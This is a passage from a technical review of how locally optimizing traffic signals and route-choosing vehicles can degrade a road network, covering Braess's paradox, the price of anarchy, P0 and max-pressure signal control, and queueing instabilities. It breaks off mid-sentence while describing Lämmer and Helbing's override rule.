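# When Locally Optimizing AI Controllers Make a Shared Network Worse: Evidence from Traffic Signals and Mixed Human-Autonomous Traffic

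## Local goals, network outcomes and how the loss is measured

On a road network, traffic signals divide green time between the approaches to a junction, and drivers choose speeds, lanes and routes. Software now makes many of these decisions, in signals that respond to measured traffic and in cars that drive and navigate themselves. Most of this software works towards a narrow goal, such as a short queue at one junction or a quick trip for one car. Traffic research since the 1960s shows that meeting such goals can make the whole network slower. A signal that shortens the wait on one road attracts drivers to it, and the extra traffic may delay everyone further along. A car that finds a faster route may join roads that are already crowded and delay the other cars on them.

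The *local objective* is what one controller or vehicle tries to optimize, such as its own delay or travel time. The *system cost* is the total delay or travel time of everyone using the network. The two differ because of *externalities*, the delays an agent causes others that its own objective leaves out. In a *user equilibrium*, no driver can save time by changing route alone, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route is quicker. The *system optimum* is the traffic pattern with the lowest system cost. In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) give the economists' explanation that the equilibrium usually misses the optimum because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others. They also think that traffic in real cities is probably closer to the equilibrium than to the optimum.

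### Braess's network

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English translation, and *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* (Smith, 2009) reworks the example as a traffic control problem.

Six units of traffic (a unit could be a thousand cars an hour) travel from one origin to one destination by two routes. Each route has a link that congests quickly, with a travel time of 10 times the flow, and a long link, with a travel time of 50 plus the flow. The link that congests quickly comes first on one route and last on the other. Traffic splits evenly, three units to each route, so every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83.

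Now a planner adds a connecting link, with a travel time of 10 plus its flow, that lets drivers use both quick-congesting links and skip both long ones. The first driver to try this takes 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 instead of 83. Others follow until all three routes take equally long, with two units of flow on each. The quick-congesting links then carry four units each, and a trip takes 40 + 52 = 92 by either old route and 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 by the new one. No driver can save time by switching back, and every trip takes 9 time units longer than before the link opened.

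The externality can be worked out exactly. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, write the full cost of one more driver on a link as ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x), where x is the flow and ℓ(x) is the travel time at that flow. The driver feels only the first term. The second is the extra delay per driver, ℓ′(x), times the x drivers who bear it. At the moment the link opens, with three units of flow on each old route, the formula gives these costs for one more driver:

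| Route | Driver's own time | Delay to others | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either old route | 83 | 33 | 116 |
| Through the new link | 70 | 60 | 130 |

A driver who switches therefore cuts their own delay by 13 but adds 27 to other drivers' delay, so total delay rises by 14. The system optimum of the enlarged network is still the old traffic pattern, with the new link unused.

Whether the new link slows drivers down depends on demand. With a total flow of 2, every driver uses the link and the trip takes 52, compared with 61 without it. With a flow of 20, as Braess and colleagues also show, nobody uses the link and the trip takes 160. Solving the same equations for the flows in between shows that the link shortens trips up to a flow of roughly 2.6, lengthens them from there to roughly 8.9, and goes unused above that.

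Closing the link is one fix, but Smith points to a milder one, which is to slow the link down. Call the fixed part of the link's travel time k, so that k = 10 in the original example. For any k from 0 to 23, each trip at equilibrium takes 92 − 9(k − 10)/13. If k is raised to 23, the new route takes 30 + 23 + 30 = 83 even when empty, so drivers don't use it and every trip takes 83 again. Now suppose k includes the wait at a signal on the connecting link, and an engineer retimes that signal until k falls to 0. The change is a clear success when measured at that signal, but every trip through the network now takes almost 99.

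### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy*, a term coined by the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, is the system cost at the worst user equilibrium divided by the cost at the system optimum. For Braess's enlarged network it is 92/83, or about 1.11, so drivers who choose their own routes spend about 11% more time travelling than they would under the best assignment. All equilibria in this model have the same total travel time, so specifying the worst one matters only in richer models, where one network can have equilibria with different totals.

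Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when every link's travel time has the form a·x + b, that is, linear in flow plus a constant. This holds for a network of any size or shape. The proof compares the equilibrium, with total cost C, to the same pattern at half the flow:

1. The full cost of one more driver on a link is 2a·x + b. At half the equilibrium flow this equals a·x + b, the travel time at the full equilibrium.
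2. An equilibrium equalizes travel times across the routes in use, so the halved pattern equalizes full costs. That makes it the optimum for half the demand.
3. The halved pattern costs at least C/4, because halving the flow cuts the a·x² part of a link's total to a quarter and the b·x part only to a half.
4. Serving the other half of the demand costs at least C/2 more, since the full cost of an extra driver does not fall as traffic grows.

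The optimum for the whole demand is therefore at least 3C/4, which is the 4/3 bound.

A network of two parallel roads reaches the bound. One road always takes 1 unit of time, the other takes x, where x is the flow on that road, and the total flow is 1. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone uses it and every trip takes 1 unit. Splitting the traffic evenly between the roads would lower the average to 3/4.

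The 4/3 bound depends heavily on the shape of the delay curve. If the second road takes x⁴ instead of x, the ratio is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases. A weaker guarantee holds for any continuous, non-decreasing delay, which is that total delay at equilibrium is no more than under the best routing of twice as much traffic. Delay at a traffic signal climbs steeply as the flow approaches what the green time can serve, so the ratio on city streets may exceed 4/3. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) found that the ratio has no finite bound in general on roads where human-driven and autonomous vehicles add different amounts of congestion.

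### What signals and autonomous vehicles decide

A signal plan has three main settings: the cycle length (the time for one full round of greens), the split (how much of the cycle each approach gets) and the offset (the lag between the green at one junction and the green at the next). A fixed-time signal follows a preset plan, and an actuated signal lengthens or ends a green as its detectors register vehicles. *Adaptive signal control* changes the timing in response to measured traffic. *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes a loop of sensing, evaluating and updating that repeats every few minutes. SCOOT and SCATS, two long-established products, adjust coordinated timings with detector data from across a network, according to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026).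 Decentralized controllers instead set each junction's timing from nearby measurements. Some newer controllers learn their timing policy by trial and error in simulation, and *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) tests chat language models as signal controllers.

An autonomous vehicle decides its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, its lane and its route. Adaptive cruise control uses radar or lidar to control speed and gap, and reacts faster than a person can. A cooperative version adds messages between vehicles so that they can travel close together as a platoon. Speed, gap and lane choices affect nearby traffic, whereas the choice of route affects roads many kilometres away. Braess's problem remains when software chooses the route instead of a person. Roughgarden and Tardos note that the same equilibrium arises so long as the software looks for each user's quickest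 path.

*Mixed autonomy* is traffic in which human-driven and autonomous vehicles share the road. The *adoption share* is the fraction of vehicles, or of junctions, under automated control. Lazar and colleagues define the share for each road, as autonomous flow divided by total flow, because the mix on a single road may be very different from the citywide figure.

*Network capacity* is the largest steady demand that a network can serve without queues growing indefinitely. It is distinct from delay. In one test in *LightSim* (2026), a paper presenting a traffic simulator, every controller served about 3,540 vehicles an hour because demand was below capacity, and the controllers differed only in how long vehicles waited. A controller that reduces delay can also reduce capacity. Smith gives a small network in which a signal that keeps reducing delay for the current traffic eventually halves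 the network's capacity.

### Three baselines

A claim that automation made a network worse needs a baseline, which may be the theoretical optimum, the network before automation, or the same network under a simpler controller. Published figures use all three baselines, which are easy to confuse.

The price of anarchy compares travel time at equilibrium with the theoretical optimum. In Braess's example, 92/83 is both the price of anarchy and the ratio of travel times after and before the new link, but only because the best use of the link is to leave it empty. If demand is 2.5 instead of 6, the two ratios differ. The link then shortens every trip from 63.75 to 62.5, but the price of anarchy is about 1.06 because the best routing would average 59. The price of anarchy can also stay at 1 while a network gets worse. Where travel time on every link is strictly proportional to flow, the equilibrium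 is also the optimum, so the ratio is exactly 1. Doubling all the travel times on such a network leaves the ratio at 1, though every trip takes twice as long. A price of anarchy above 1 therefore means that a better routing exists, but it does not show that automation did any damage, since human drivers produce such ratios without automation.

Most field reports on adaptive signals compare the network with its own past. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* page reports that travel times fell by just over 9% across eight corridors in Florida and by up to 51% on weekdays in a pilot in the Phoenix area. Much of that spread may reflect the old timings rather than the adaptive systems. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2013) names the quality of the old timings as the largest source of uncertainty about the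 benefits. Some of the most dramatic results, such as 90% fewer stops, came from comparisons with badly configured or long outdated plans. Signal timings also lose around 3% of their performance a year, so the longer an agency waits to take its "after" measurements, the better the new system tends to look. Switching the system on and off over a short period would be a fairer test, but FHWA notes that agencies find it hard to defend turning off equipment they have just bought.

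Comparing an automated controller with a simpler one helps show whether the automation itself produced the gain. *Queue-Responsive Adaptive Signal Control vs. Webster Optimization* (2026) tested this at one simulated junction. The adaptive controller cut delay by 14.3% against an arbitrary fixed plan, but retiming that plan with Webster's classical formula cut delay by 4.8%, so the adaptive controller's advantage over the retimed plan is about 10%. The choice of baseline also affects the reported gain in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026). Average delay under its learned controller was 27.22 seconds per vehicle, which is 46.3% less than under fixed timing (50.69 seconds) but 34.4% less than under an actuated signal (41.52 seconds).

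On a real street, the gain can disappear. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) examined an adaptive system in Omaha, Nebraska, on a corridor that already had good timings. Even after a second round of adjustments, travel times were longer than under the old timings, in most cases by less than 10%. The system did worst when demand exceeded capacity, and the city switched it off for the evening peak. It shortened its cycles sensibly when the COVID-19 lockdown reduced traffic, which fits the authors' view that adaptive control helps in atypical conditions but cannot beat a good fixed plan when demand is similar every day. The study is solid evidence that an adaptive system can perform worse than the plan it replaced, but much weaker evidence of a conflict between local and network goals, because a poorly tuned controller would produce the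 same results.

Telling those two explanations apart requires measurements well beyond the corridor, which few evaluations include. According to FHWA, many report only end-to-end travel time along the main road, with at most a few hours of manual counts on the side streets. Only a handful follow trips that take other paths through the network. If a retimed corridor draws drivers from parallel roads or pushes its queues onto them, an evaluation limited to the corridor will show the gain there but not the loss elsewhere.

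## Traffic signals that respond to delay while drivers respond to the signals

When a signal gives one road more green time, some drivers switch to that road. An adaptive signal measures the new traffic flows and changes its timing again, and the new delays lead more drivers to change route. Most methods for setting signals ignore this loop and treat the flows as fixed.

Smith credits the traffic researcher Richard Allsop with first stating, in 1974, that signal calculations need to allow for route choice. In *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, Smith (1979) combined route choice with Webster's method, a standard way of dividing green time, and found that the method severely reduced the capacity of a small network. In *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings*, Dickson (1981) considered repeatedly optimizing signal timings for current flows, an intuitive way to steer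 drivers towards a better equilibrium. In Dickson's example, this does not find the best timings and can leave the network worse off than before.

### How reducing delay can halve capacity

Smith's 2009 paper contains the clearest version of the problem. Two roads lead from one origin to the same signal and on to one destination. The first road is short and narrow. The second is longer but twice as wide, so it has twice the *saturation flow*, the rate at which vehicles leave an approach while its light is green. For example, the short road might discharge 15 vehicles a minute and the wide road 30.

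Suppose that drivers have settled into an equilibrium in which both roads take equally long and the short road carries more traffic. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The short road takes less driving time, so equal trip times mean that its drivers wait longer at the signal.
2. More drivers use the short road and each of them waits longer, so the signal can reduce the total delay of the current traffic by moving some green time to the short road.
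3. The wait falls on the short road and rises on the wide one, and some drivers switch to the short road.
4. The short road now carries even more traffic, its drivers still wait longer, and the signal moves more green time to it.

This continues until the short road has all the green time and all the traffic. The junction can then pass only 15 vehicles a minute, although it could pass 30 if the wide road had the green time. With a steady demand of 20 vehicles a minute, which the roads could easily carry, the queue would keep growing indefinitely under this signal rule. This loop reduces the network's capacity, whereas Braess's extra link lengthened trips by a fixed amount.

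The example depends on the short road having less capacity. If it had more, the same drift would shift green time to the road that can move more vehicles per second of green. The assumption that the short road starts with more traffic is less restrictive, because at low demand everyone takes the short road anyway.

### Why the P0 policy restores the lost capacity

Smith's remedy is the *P0 policy*, which sets the green times so that saturation flow multiplied by delay is the same on both approaches, or s₁d₁ = s₂d₂. The wide road has twice the saturation flow, so drivers on the short road wait twice as long as drivers on the wide one.

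Suppose the short road saves one minute of driving. Drivers use both roads only if the waits differ by one minute. Under P0, this happens when the wait is two minutes on the short road and one on the wide road. If heavier demand raises the waits to 3 and 1.5 minutes, the difference exceeds the minute saved, so drivers move to the wide road. As demand approaches 30 vehicles a minute, the wide road gets nearly all the traffic and green time. Congestion under P0 therefore moves drivers towards the road with more capacity, whereas delay minimization kept moving them away from it.

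Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, extended this to networks of any layout. Their method is to treat red time as a kind of traffic. If approach i has saturation flow sᵢ and is red for a share rᵢ of the time, it loses sᵢrᵢ of its discharge capacity, as if that many phantom vehicles were using it. They assume that the delay fᵢ at the signal depends only on the sum of the real flow xᵢ and this phantom flow. With cᵢ for the driving time along the road, they define one function for the whole network:

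V = Σᵢ [ ∫₀^(xᵢ) cᵢ(u) du + ∫₀^(xᵢ + sᵢrᵢ) fᵢ(u) du ]

Adding a little flow to approach i raises V at the rate cᵢ + fᵢ, which is a driver's travel time on that road. Adding a little red time raises V at the rate sᵢfᵢ, the product of saturation flow and delay that P0 balances. A driver who switches to a quicker route therefore lowers V, and so does a P0 signal that moves green time to the approach with the higher product. V grows without limit as any approach nears saturation, so a process that keeps lowering V never reaches saturation. The paper proves that, for any steady demand the network can serve, travel times stay bounded while drivers and signals adjust together. It also proves convergence to equilibrium for one specific adjustment process.

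However, V is not the system cost. P0 protects capacity but does not minimize total delay, and at low demand another rule may well give shorter trips.

### Equal saturation and the loss of an even split

An approach's saturation ratio is its flow divided by the most traffic it could discharge in its share of green time. Webster's method essentially makes this ratio equal on competing approaches. Cantelmo, Viti and Rinaldi (2016) note in *A network-wide assessment of local signal control policies' performance in practical implementations* that equal saturation has been regarded as the most popular local policy. Smith showed in 2009 that this policy can be unstable even when the two roads are identical, and Smith and Mounce (2011) gave more detail in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*.

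Two identical roads, each with saturation flow s, together carry T vehicles a minute, where T is less than s. X₁ and X₂ are the shares of traffic on each road, and G₁ and G₂ are the shares of green time. Equal saturation ratios require TX₁/(sG₁) = TX₂/(sG₂). Each pair of shares adds up to 1, so G₁ = X₁ and G₂ = X₂.

The travel time on road 1, leaving out a constant that is the same for both roads, has two parts. Driving time is ATX₁, where A measures how much each extra vehicle a minute slows the road. Delay at the signal is BTX₁/[sG₁(sG₁ − TX₁)], the part of Webster's delay formula that accounts for random arrivals. With G₁ = X₁ the delay simplifies to BT/[s(s − T)X₁]. The busier road therefore has the *shorter* wait, because the signal has given it more green time. Subtracting the travel time on road 2 from that on road 1 gives:

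C₁ − C₂ = T(X₁ − X₂) · [A − B/(s(s − T)X₁X₂)]

If the bracket is positive, the busier road is slower and drivers drift back towards an even split. If it is negative, the busier road is quicker and attracts still more drivers. Close to an even split, X₁X₂ is about 1/4, so the bracket changes sign when A = 4B/[s(s − T)]. Rearranging this gives the flow at which the even split loses its stability:

T = s − 4B/(As)

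With s = 30 vehicles a minute, B = 0.45 (the value in Webster's formula) and A = 0.01, the last term is 1.8/0.3 = 6. The even split becomes unstable at T = 24, or 80% of capacity. At 27 vehicles a minute, for example, a 60:40 split adds 23 seconds to the constant for drivers on the busier road and 27 for those on the quieter one.

Below 24 the even split survives small disturbances but not large ones. The bracket is also zero where X₁X₂ = B/[As(s − T)], which marks the point of no return:

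| Total flow (vehicles a minute) | Share on the busier road beyond which all traffic drifts there |
|---|---|
| 12 | 91% |
| 18 | 85% |
| 21 | 79% |
| 23 | 69% |
| 24 or more | Anything above 50% |

A brief closure of one road could push traffic past this point, and traffic would not return to an even split when the road reopened.

Liu and Smith (2015), in *Route choice and traffic signal control*, computed traffic's paths from many starting points and found the same pattern. They used B = 0.5 and two values of A. The formula puts the threshold at about 23.3 vehicles a minute for A = 0.01 but only 18.9 for A = 0.006, so roads that slow down less as they fill up are more prone to the instability. With a different delay formula, the even split was unstable throughout. With that same formula, P0 brought every path back to the even split.

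The harm from this instability is less clear. The two roads have the same saturation flow, so shifting all the traffic to one of them does not reduce capacity. At 25 vehicles a minute, the shift raises the average of the variable part of the trip time from 16.5 to 19.5 seconds. Above 27 vehicles a minute, it lowers the average, because a signal that serves only one road wastes less green time on random gaps in the traffic. The example is therefore better evidence of unpredictability than of a large loss. The loss can be much greater on roads of unequal width. The rule still gives the busier road the shorter wait there, so traffic that starts on a short, narrow road may stay on it until it is full.

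### Max-pressure control when drivers choose their routes

*Max-pressure control* gives green to the movements with the largest weighted difference between upstream and downstream queues. It has been proven to serve any demand within the network's capacity, but the proof relies on several assumptions. Al Asif and colleagues list among them that vehicles turn with fixed probabilities, regardless of the signals.

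Smith, Liu and Mounce drop that assumption in an example with one junction and four roads. Road 1 is the shortest and can discharge 2 vehicles a second when green. Roads 2, 3 and 4 are progressively longer, can discharge 1 vehicle a second each, and get green together. The signal may give these three roads at most 4/7 of the green time, perhaps because road 1 is a high street whose shops need passing trade. The junction can therefore discharge at most 2 × 3/7 + 3 × 4/7 = 18/7, or about 2.57, vehicles a second.

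The table shows the case of 2.5 vehicles a second, with illustrative driving times and the green time divided equally between road 1 and the other three. Every trip takes 160 seconds, so no driver has a reason to switch.

| Road | Driving time (s) | Wait (s) | Queue (vehicles) | Saturation flow × wait | Saturation flow × queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 110 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
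| 3 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 130 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

P0 compares saturation flow multiplied by wait, which is 120 for road 1 and 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 for the others, so the signal stays as it is. Max-pressure compares saturation flow multiplied by queue, which is 120 for road 1 and 60 for the others, so it moves green time to road 1. Road 1 has a long queue because drivers accept a longer wait there in return for a shorter drive. More green time cannot remove that queue for long because it attracts more drivers.

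Road 1 can serve at most 2 vehicles a second, even with all the green time. When demand is higher, some drivers must use the longer roads, and at equilibrium road 1 must have the longest wait, b₁. A queue equals the wait multiplied by the discharge rate. If G₁ is road 1's share of green time and G₂ is the share of the other three roads, road 1 has a pressure of 4G₁b₁, while the others together have less than 3G₂b₁. Since G₁ is at least 3/7 and G₂ at most 4/7, 4G₁ is at least 12/7 and 3G₂ is at most 12/7. Road 1 therefore always has the higher pressure, and the rule keeps moving green time to it. But road 1 can't serve all the demand, so no equilibrium exists for any demand between 2 and 18/7. The paper concludes that gradual adjustment would make the queues grow without limit.

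A related rule makes green shares proportional to the exponential of these pressures. It fails on the same network between 2.5 and 18/7. P0 has an equilibrium across the whole range.

The max-pressure rule in this proof is a smoothed version that shifts green time gradually instead of giving all of it to one side in each time slot. The cap on green time mainly keeps the example simple. Smith, Iryo and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic control which maximises network throughput*, likewise found that a continuous version of max-pressure can fail to serve demand within the network's capacity when drivers choose their own routes. These examples prove that the guarantee for fixed routes does not extend to route choice, but they don't show how often it fails on real networks.

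### Where P0 fails

P0 has its own limits, the simplest of which is demand above capacity. In two small networks, the 2019 paper found that both P0 and max-pressure served fewer vehicles as demand rose further above capacity. The paper proposes that once demand passes a chosen level, the signal should keep the green times it had at that level. Throughput in both networks then stays at its maximum.

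The 2015 model also leaves out the road space that queues take up. Smith, Viti and colleagues (2023), in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail*, give an example in which P0 does not maximize capacity once queues have physical length, even when every road has room for a very long queue. According to the review in Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025), *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, this happens because an equilibrium under P0 does not always exist in such models. Under suitable conditions, a modified version of the policy has an equilibrium for any demand within capacity.

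Satsukawa and colleagues' own contribution concerns moderate demand, where earlier work had left open whether P0 leads to a single outcome. They used two roads like Smith's, with saturation flows of 1 and 2 vehicles a second and driving times of 30 and 60 seconds, and calculated every equilibrium as demand rose from near zero to capacity. With Webster's delay formula they found three ranges:

- At low demand there is one equilibrium, with all traffic on the short road. P0 still gives some green time to the empty wide road, because the formula assigns a delay to that road even when nobody uses it.
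- At moderate demand there are two stable equilibria, one with everyone on the short road and one with traffic on both, and an unstable one between them.
- At high demand there is again one equilibrium, and traffic moves to the wide road as demand nears capacity. This confirms that P0 maximizes capacity in this network.

In the middle range of demand, the outcome depends on earlier traffic. As demand rises towards a peak, traffic stays on the short road for as long as possible. After the peak, it stays spread over both roads at demand levels where it had earlier used only one, and trips take longer. Their equations give the size of the loss. When both roads are in use, P0 and equal trip times together fix the waits at 60 and 30 seconds, so each trip takes 90 seconds. At a demand of 0.97 vehicles a second and with the most variable arrivals they considered, a trip takes roughly 83 seconds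 in the equilibrium on the short road. Drivers after the peak would spend about 9% longer on the same journey.

This result depends on the delay formula. One common setting of an alternative formula gave a single equilibrium at every demand level. Another gave two stable equilibria at moderate demand, but here the better one put almost all drivers on the wide road. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest adding route guidance or limits on inflow after the peak. They caution that their network has only two routes, and evidence from realistic networks is also thin. Cantelmo and colleagues observed in 2016 that researchers had done little to evaluate local policies such as P0 in real-life scenarios.

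### How fast drivers must reroute

Smith's capacity-halving argument holds at almost any speed of adjustment, as long as some drivers switch routes and the signals shift some green time toward them. The speed determines whether the drift takes years or days, and so whether conditions stay the same long enough for it to finish.

Smith and Mounce discuss a simple model in which, each day, a fraction k of the drivers on the slower road switches to the other road for every minute of difference in travel time. In the equal-saturation example at 27 vehicles a minute, a small imbalance then grows by a factor of 1 + 0.27k a day. It doubles in 26 days if k = 0.1 and in about three if k = 1. Smith and Mounce point out that nobody knows how many drivers switch for a given difference in travel time, even for two roads, and they call for empirical studies.

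How often signals are retimed also matters. Most urban signals still run fixed plans that engineers revise only every three to five years, according to Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*. Drivers have ample time to settle on routes between revisions, so the feedback between signals and drivers is very slow. It still exists, because each new plan is based on traffic that the old plan helped to shape. Jiang and colleagues distinguish timings that are optimal for the traffic they attract from timings that are optimal overall. Smith's final state, with all the green time on the short road, is optimal only in the first sense.

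They tested daily retiming in a simulation of downtown Denver in which travellers chose whether to drive and which route to take. Their controller made small changes each day to improve a network-wide measure, the benefits of the trips served minus their travel costs. It reduced congestion and served more trips than fixed timings or a responsive controller, and conditions varied less from day to day. However, the controller searches for timings that suit the traffic those timings attract, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best overall result.

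Navigation apps can redirect drivers within minutes of a road becoming quicker, whereas a commuter may need days to notice the change. If the imbalance in the equal-saturation example doubled every three routing updates instead of every three days, traffic could shift to one road within one rush hour. This is only a rough guide, because the delay formula describes average conditions over longer periods and captures little of the minute-by-minute variation.

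Very fast rerouting also causes a separate problem, overshooting. At 18 vehicles a minute, the even split is stable if drivers respond gradually, but in the same model it becomes unstable once k exceeds about 22. At that point, a difference of under three seconds is enough to make every driver on the slower road switch, and traffic swings back and forth between the roads. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) describes drivers' responsiveness with a parameter that runs from zero, where they ignore traffic information and choose at random, to infinity, where they all take the route that looks quickest. Software that always picks the quickest route has infinite responsiveness, so it can crowd many vehicles onto the same road at once. Smith wrote in 2009 that the stability of networks with very fast reactions had received too little attention.

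Autonomous vehicles could go further and plan around the signal's response. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated 15 vehicles, 10 of them autonomous, with two routes and an adaptive signal. All 15 started on the same route, and no vehicle could save time by switching on its own. When three autonomous vehicles switched together, they arrived sooner once the signal had adjusted, but other vehicles took longer and total travel time rose. A fleet operator could search for such groups by running simulations overnight, though it would need to know everyone's departure times and destinations as well as the signal's control logic. The search also quickly becomes impractical, because even 15 vehicles choosing between two routes have 32,768 possible combinations of choices. The paper presents the example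 as proof that such groups can exist and leaves open whether they would form on real roads.

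## Traffic signals that serve their own queues at the expense of the network

Signals can slow a network even when every driver keeps to a fixed route, because each junction releases traffic that the next one has to serve. A signal that times its greens for its own queues therefore also determines when neighbouring junctions are overloaded and when they are empty, and it may fill the road ahead until no more vehicles can enter.

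The first clear examples came from factory scheduling. Kumar and Seidman (1990), in *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems*, showed that when machines follow separate scheduling rules instead of a common plan and parts travel in loops between them, some of these rules require unlimited storage space, even if switching between part types takes no time. Rybko and Stolyar published a closely related example in 1992. Gamarnik and Meyn (2006), in *On Exponential Ergodicity of Multiclass Queueing Networks*, trace both results to the same two-station network.

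### Two stations with spare capacity and a growing queue

Flow A visits station 1 and then station 2, while flow B visits station 2 and then station 1. One job of each flow arrives per unit of time. A job takes 0.1 units at its first stop and 0.6 at its second, so each station has 0.7 units of work per unit of time, a 70% load. Both stations give priority to jobs at their second stop.

Suppose that 100 A jobs are waiting at station 1 and the rest of the network is empty.

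1. Station 1 can pass on 10 A jobs per unit of time, but station 2 can finish only 1/0.6 = 1.67. A queue of A jobs soon forms at station 2.
2. These A jobs are about to leave, so station 2 serves them ahead of the B jobs that are just arriving. B jobs pile up there at a rate of 1 per unit of time.
3. New A jobs also arrive at a rate of 1, so the number of A jobs in the network falls by only 0.67 per unit of time. Clearing them takes 100/0.67 = 150 units.
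4. By then the A jobs have gone, but 150 B jobs are waiting at station 2. The situation is a mirror image of the start, with a queue half as long again.

The next round leaves 225 A jobs at station 1, and the queue keeps growing by half each round. In general, if the second stop takes m units, a queue of N jobs clears in N/(1/m − 1) units, and the same number of jobs of the other flow arrive in that time. Each round therefore multiplies the queue by m/(1 − m), which is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 here. Gamarnik and Meyn use the same ratio in a version where the first stop takes no time. The length of the first stop doesn't affect the ratio as long as it is shorter than the second. The queue grows when m exceeds one half. At m = 0.45, the factor is 0.82 and the queue shrinks toward zero.

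The stations have spare capacity but can't use it at the right time. In the first round, station 1 spends 25 of 150 time units on 250 A jobs that take 0.1 units each. It is idle for the rest because the B jobs it could be finishing are stuck at station 2. *Running in Circles* (2014) explains such cases using a virtual station. If two kinds of work at different stations never happen at the same time, they behave as though they shared one server. Here the two second stops form a virtual station with a load of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than any server can handle. Checking each station separately misses this limit because each has a load of only 70%.

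The example assumes strict priorities and unlimited waiting room. The flows must also run in opposite directions, since otherwise a station could not starve the one that feeds it. Finally, something has to create the first queue. If the network begins empty and one job of each flow arrives at the start of every time unit, every job leaves after 0.7 units and no queue forms. With random arrivals, a queue long enough to trigger the instability eventually forms. The instability also depends on the priorities and loads. *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (2012) identifies priority for departing jobs at both stations as the dangerous combination. *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026) still uses the network as a test case, at an average load of 95% per station.

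Giving priority to departing jobs is a plausible local rule, but it doesn't minimize local waiting, which would require serving the quickest jobs first. In this example the entering jobs are the quickest, and the queue of 100 would clear if both stations served them first. The example therefore shows that separate rules can waste the stations' capacity, but not that local optimization causes the waste.

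Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, simulated two neighbouring junctions under a clearing policy, which keeps a light green until the queue has gone. A suitable clearing policy is optimal at either junction alone. But when traffic ran both ways between the junctions, with 1,100 vehicles an hour in each flow, the queues grew without limit. For long periods each signal stayed green for a street that had already cleared, because the vehicles it could have served were waiting at a red light at the other junction. Lämmer and Helbing add that every road network has loops like this, because there is always some path from one junction to another and back.

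A network that passes a stability test can still perform badly. Gamarnik and Meyn constructed a policy that switches at random between a stable rule and an unstable one from Rybko and Stolyar. Under this policy, queues settle into a steady long-run pattern, but extremely long queues are much more common than in most stable queueing systems.

### A local priority rule and the safeguard it needs

Lämmer and Helbing wanted to keep control local without this instability. Their signals have no fixed cycle. For each approach i, the controller predicts how many vehicles the next green will have to serve (nᵢ) and how much green time they need (gᵢ). The prediction includes vehicles still on their way, so a signal can turn green just as a group arrives. The controller then gives green to the approach with the highest priority index:

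πᵢ = nᵢ / (pᵢ + τᵢ + gᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the changeover time remaining before approach i can get a green light, and pᵢ is a penalty for interrupting the approach that currently has one. For that approach itself, pᵢ is zero. The index is roughly the number of vehicles served per second, allowing for time lost in switching.

The formula comes from comparing two options. Suppose approach 1 has green. Finishing its queue first makes the n₂ vehicles on approach 2 wait another τ₁ + g₁ seconds. Switching now makes the n₁ vehicles on approach 1 wait τ₂ + g₂ seconds, plus the extra changeover to switch back. The option with less total waiting serves the approach with the higher index first.

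For example, suppose a one-lane side street that discharges 0.5 vehicles a second has the green and 5 vehicles left to serve, which takes 10 seconds. A two-lane main street that discharges 1 vehicle a second has 20 vehicles waiting, and each changeover takes 5 seconds. Finishing the side street first makes the 20 main-street vehicles wait 10 seconds longer, which adds 200 vehicle-seconds of waiting. Switching immediately makes the 5 side-street vehicles wait 30 seconds, for the 20-second main-street green and two changeovers, which adds only 150. The main street also has the higher index, at 20/30 = 0.67 compared with 5/10 = 0.5 for the side street, so the signal switches.

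The same numbers show a bias towards wide roads. An approach's index equals its saturation flow while it is clearing its queue and is always lower while it is waiting. The side street has a lower saturation flow than the main street, so it can't interrupt the main street's queue. But as soon as the main street has more than 10 vehicles to serve, it can interrupt the side street. Each interruption also adds time lost to changeovers.

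Lämmer and Helbing tested the priority rule at one simulated junction with two two-lane main streets and two one-lane side streets, each served separately. They measured demand by utilization, the sum over all approaches of flow divided by saturation flow. In light traffic the rule gave shorter queues than a fixed 120-second cycle. Above a utilization of about 0.6, it served the side streets too rarely or too briefly, and queues grew indefinitely. With their side-street flows, that limit is about 720 vehicles an hour on each main street, whereas the fixed cycle can serve up to 1,140.

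This junction had no neighbours, so the failure came from forecasting only a few seconds ahead, not from ignoring other junctions. Forecasting further is hard. On a 300-metre road with traffic moving at 50 km/h, a signal can forecast arrivals at most 30 to 40 seconds ahead, which is about twice the travel time from the next junction. Later arrivals depend on how the neighbouring signal responds to decisions the first signal has not yet made. Lämmer and Helbing note that a central controller has the same problem if it responds flexibly to traffic.

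Their solution is a second rule that overrides the first. An approach joins a waiting list once the number of vehicles it needs to serve exceeds a critical value:

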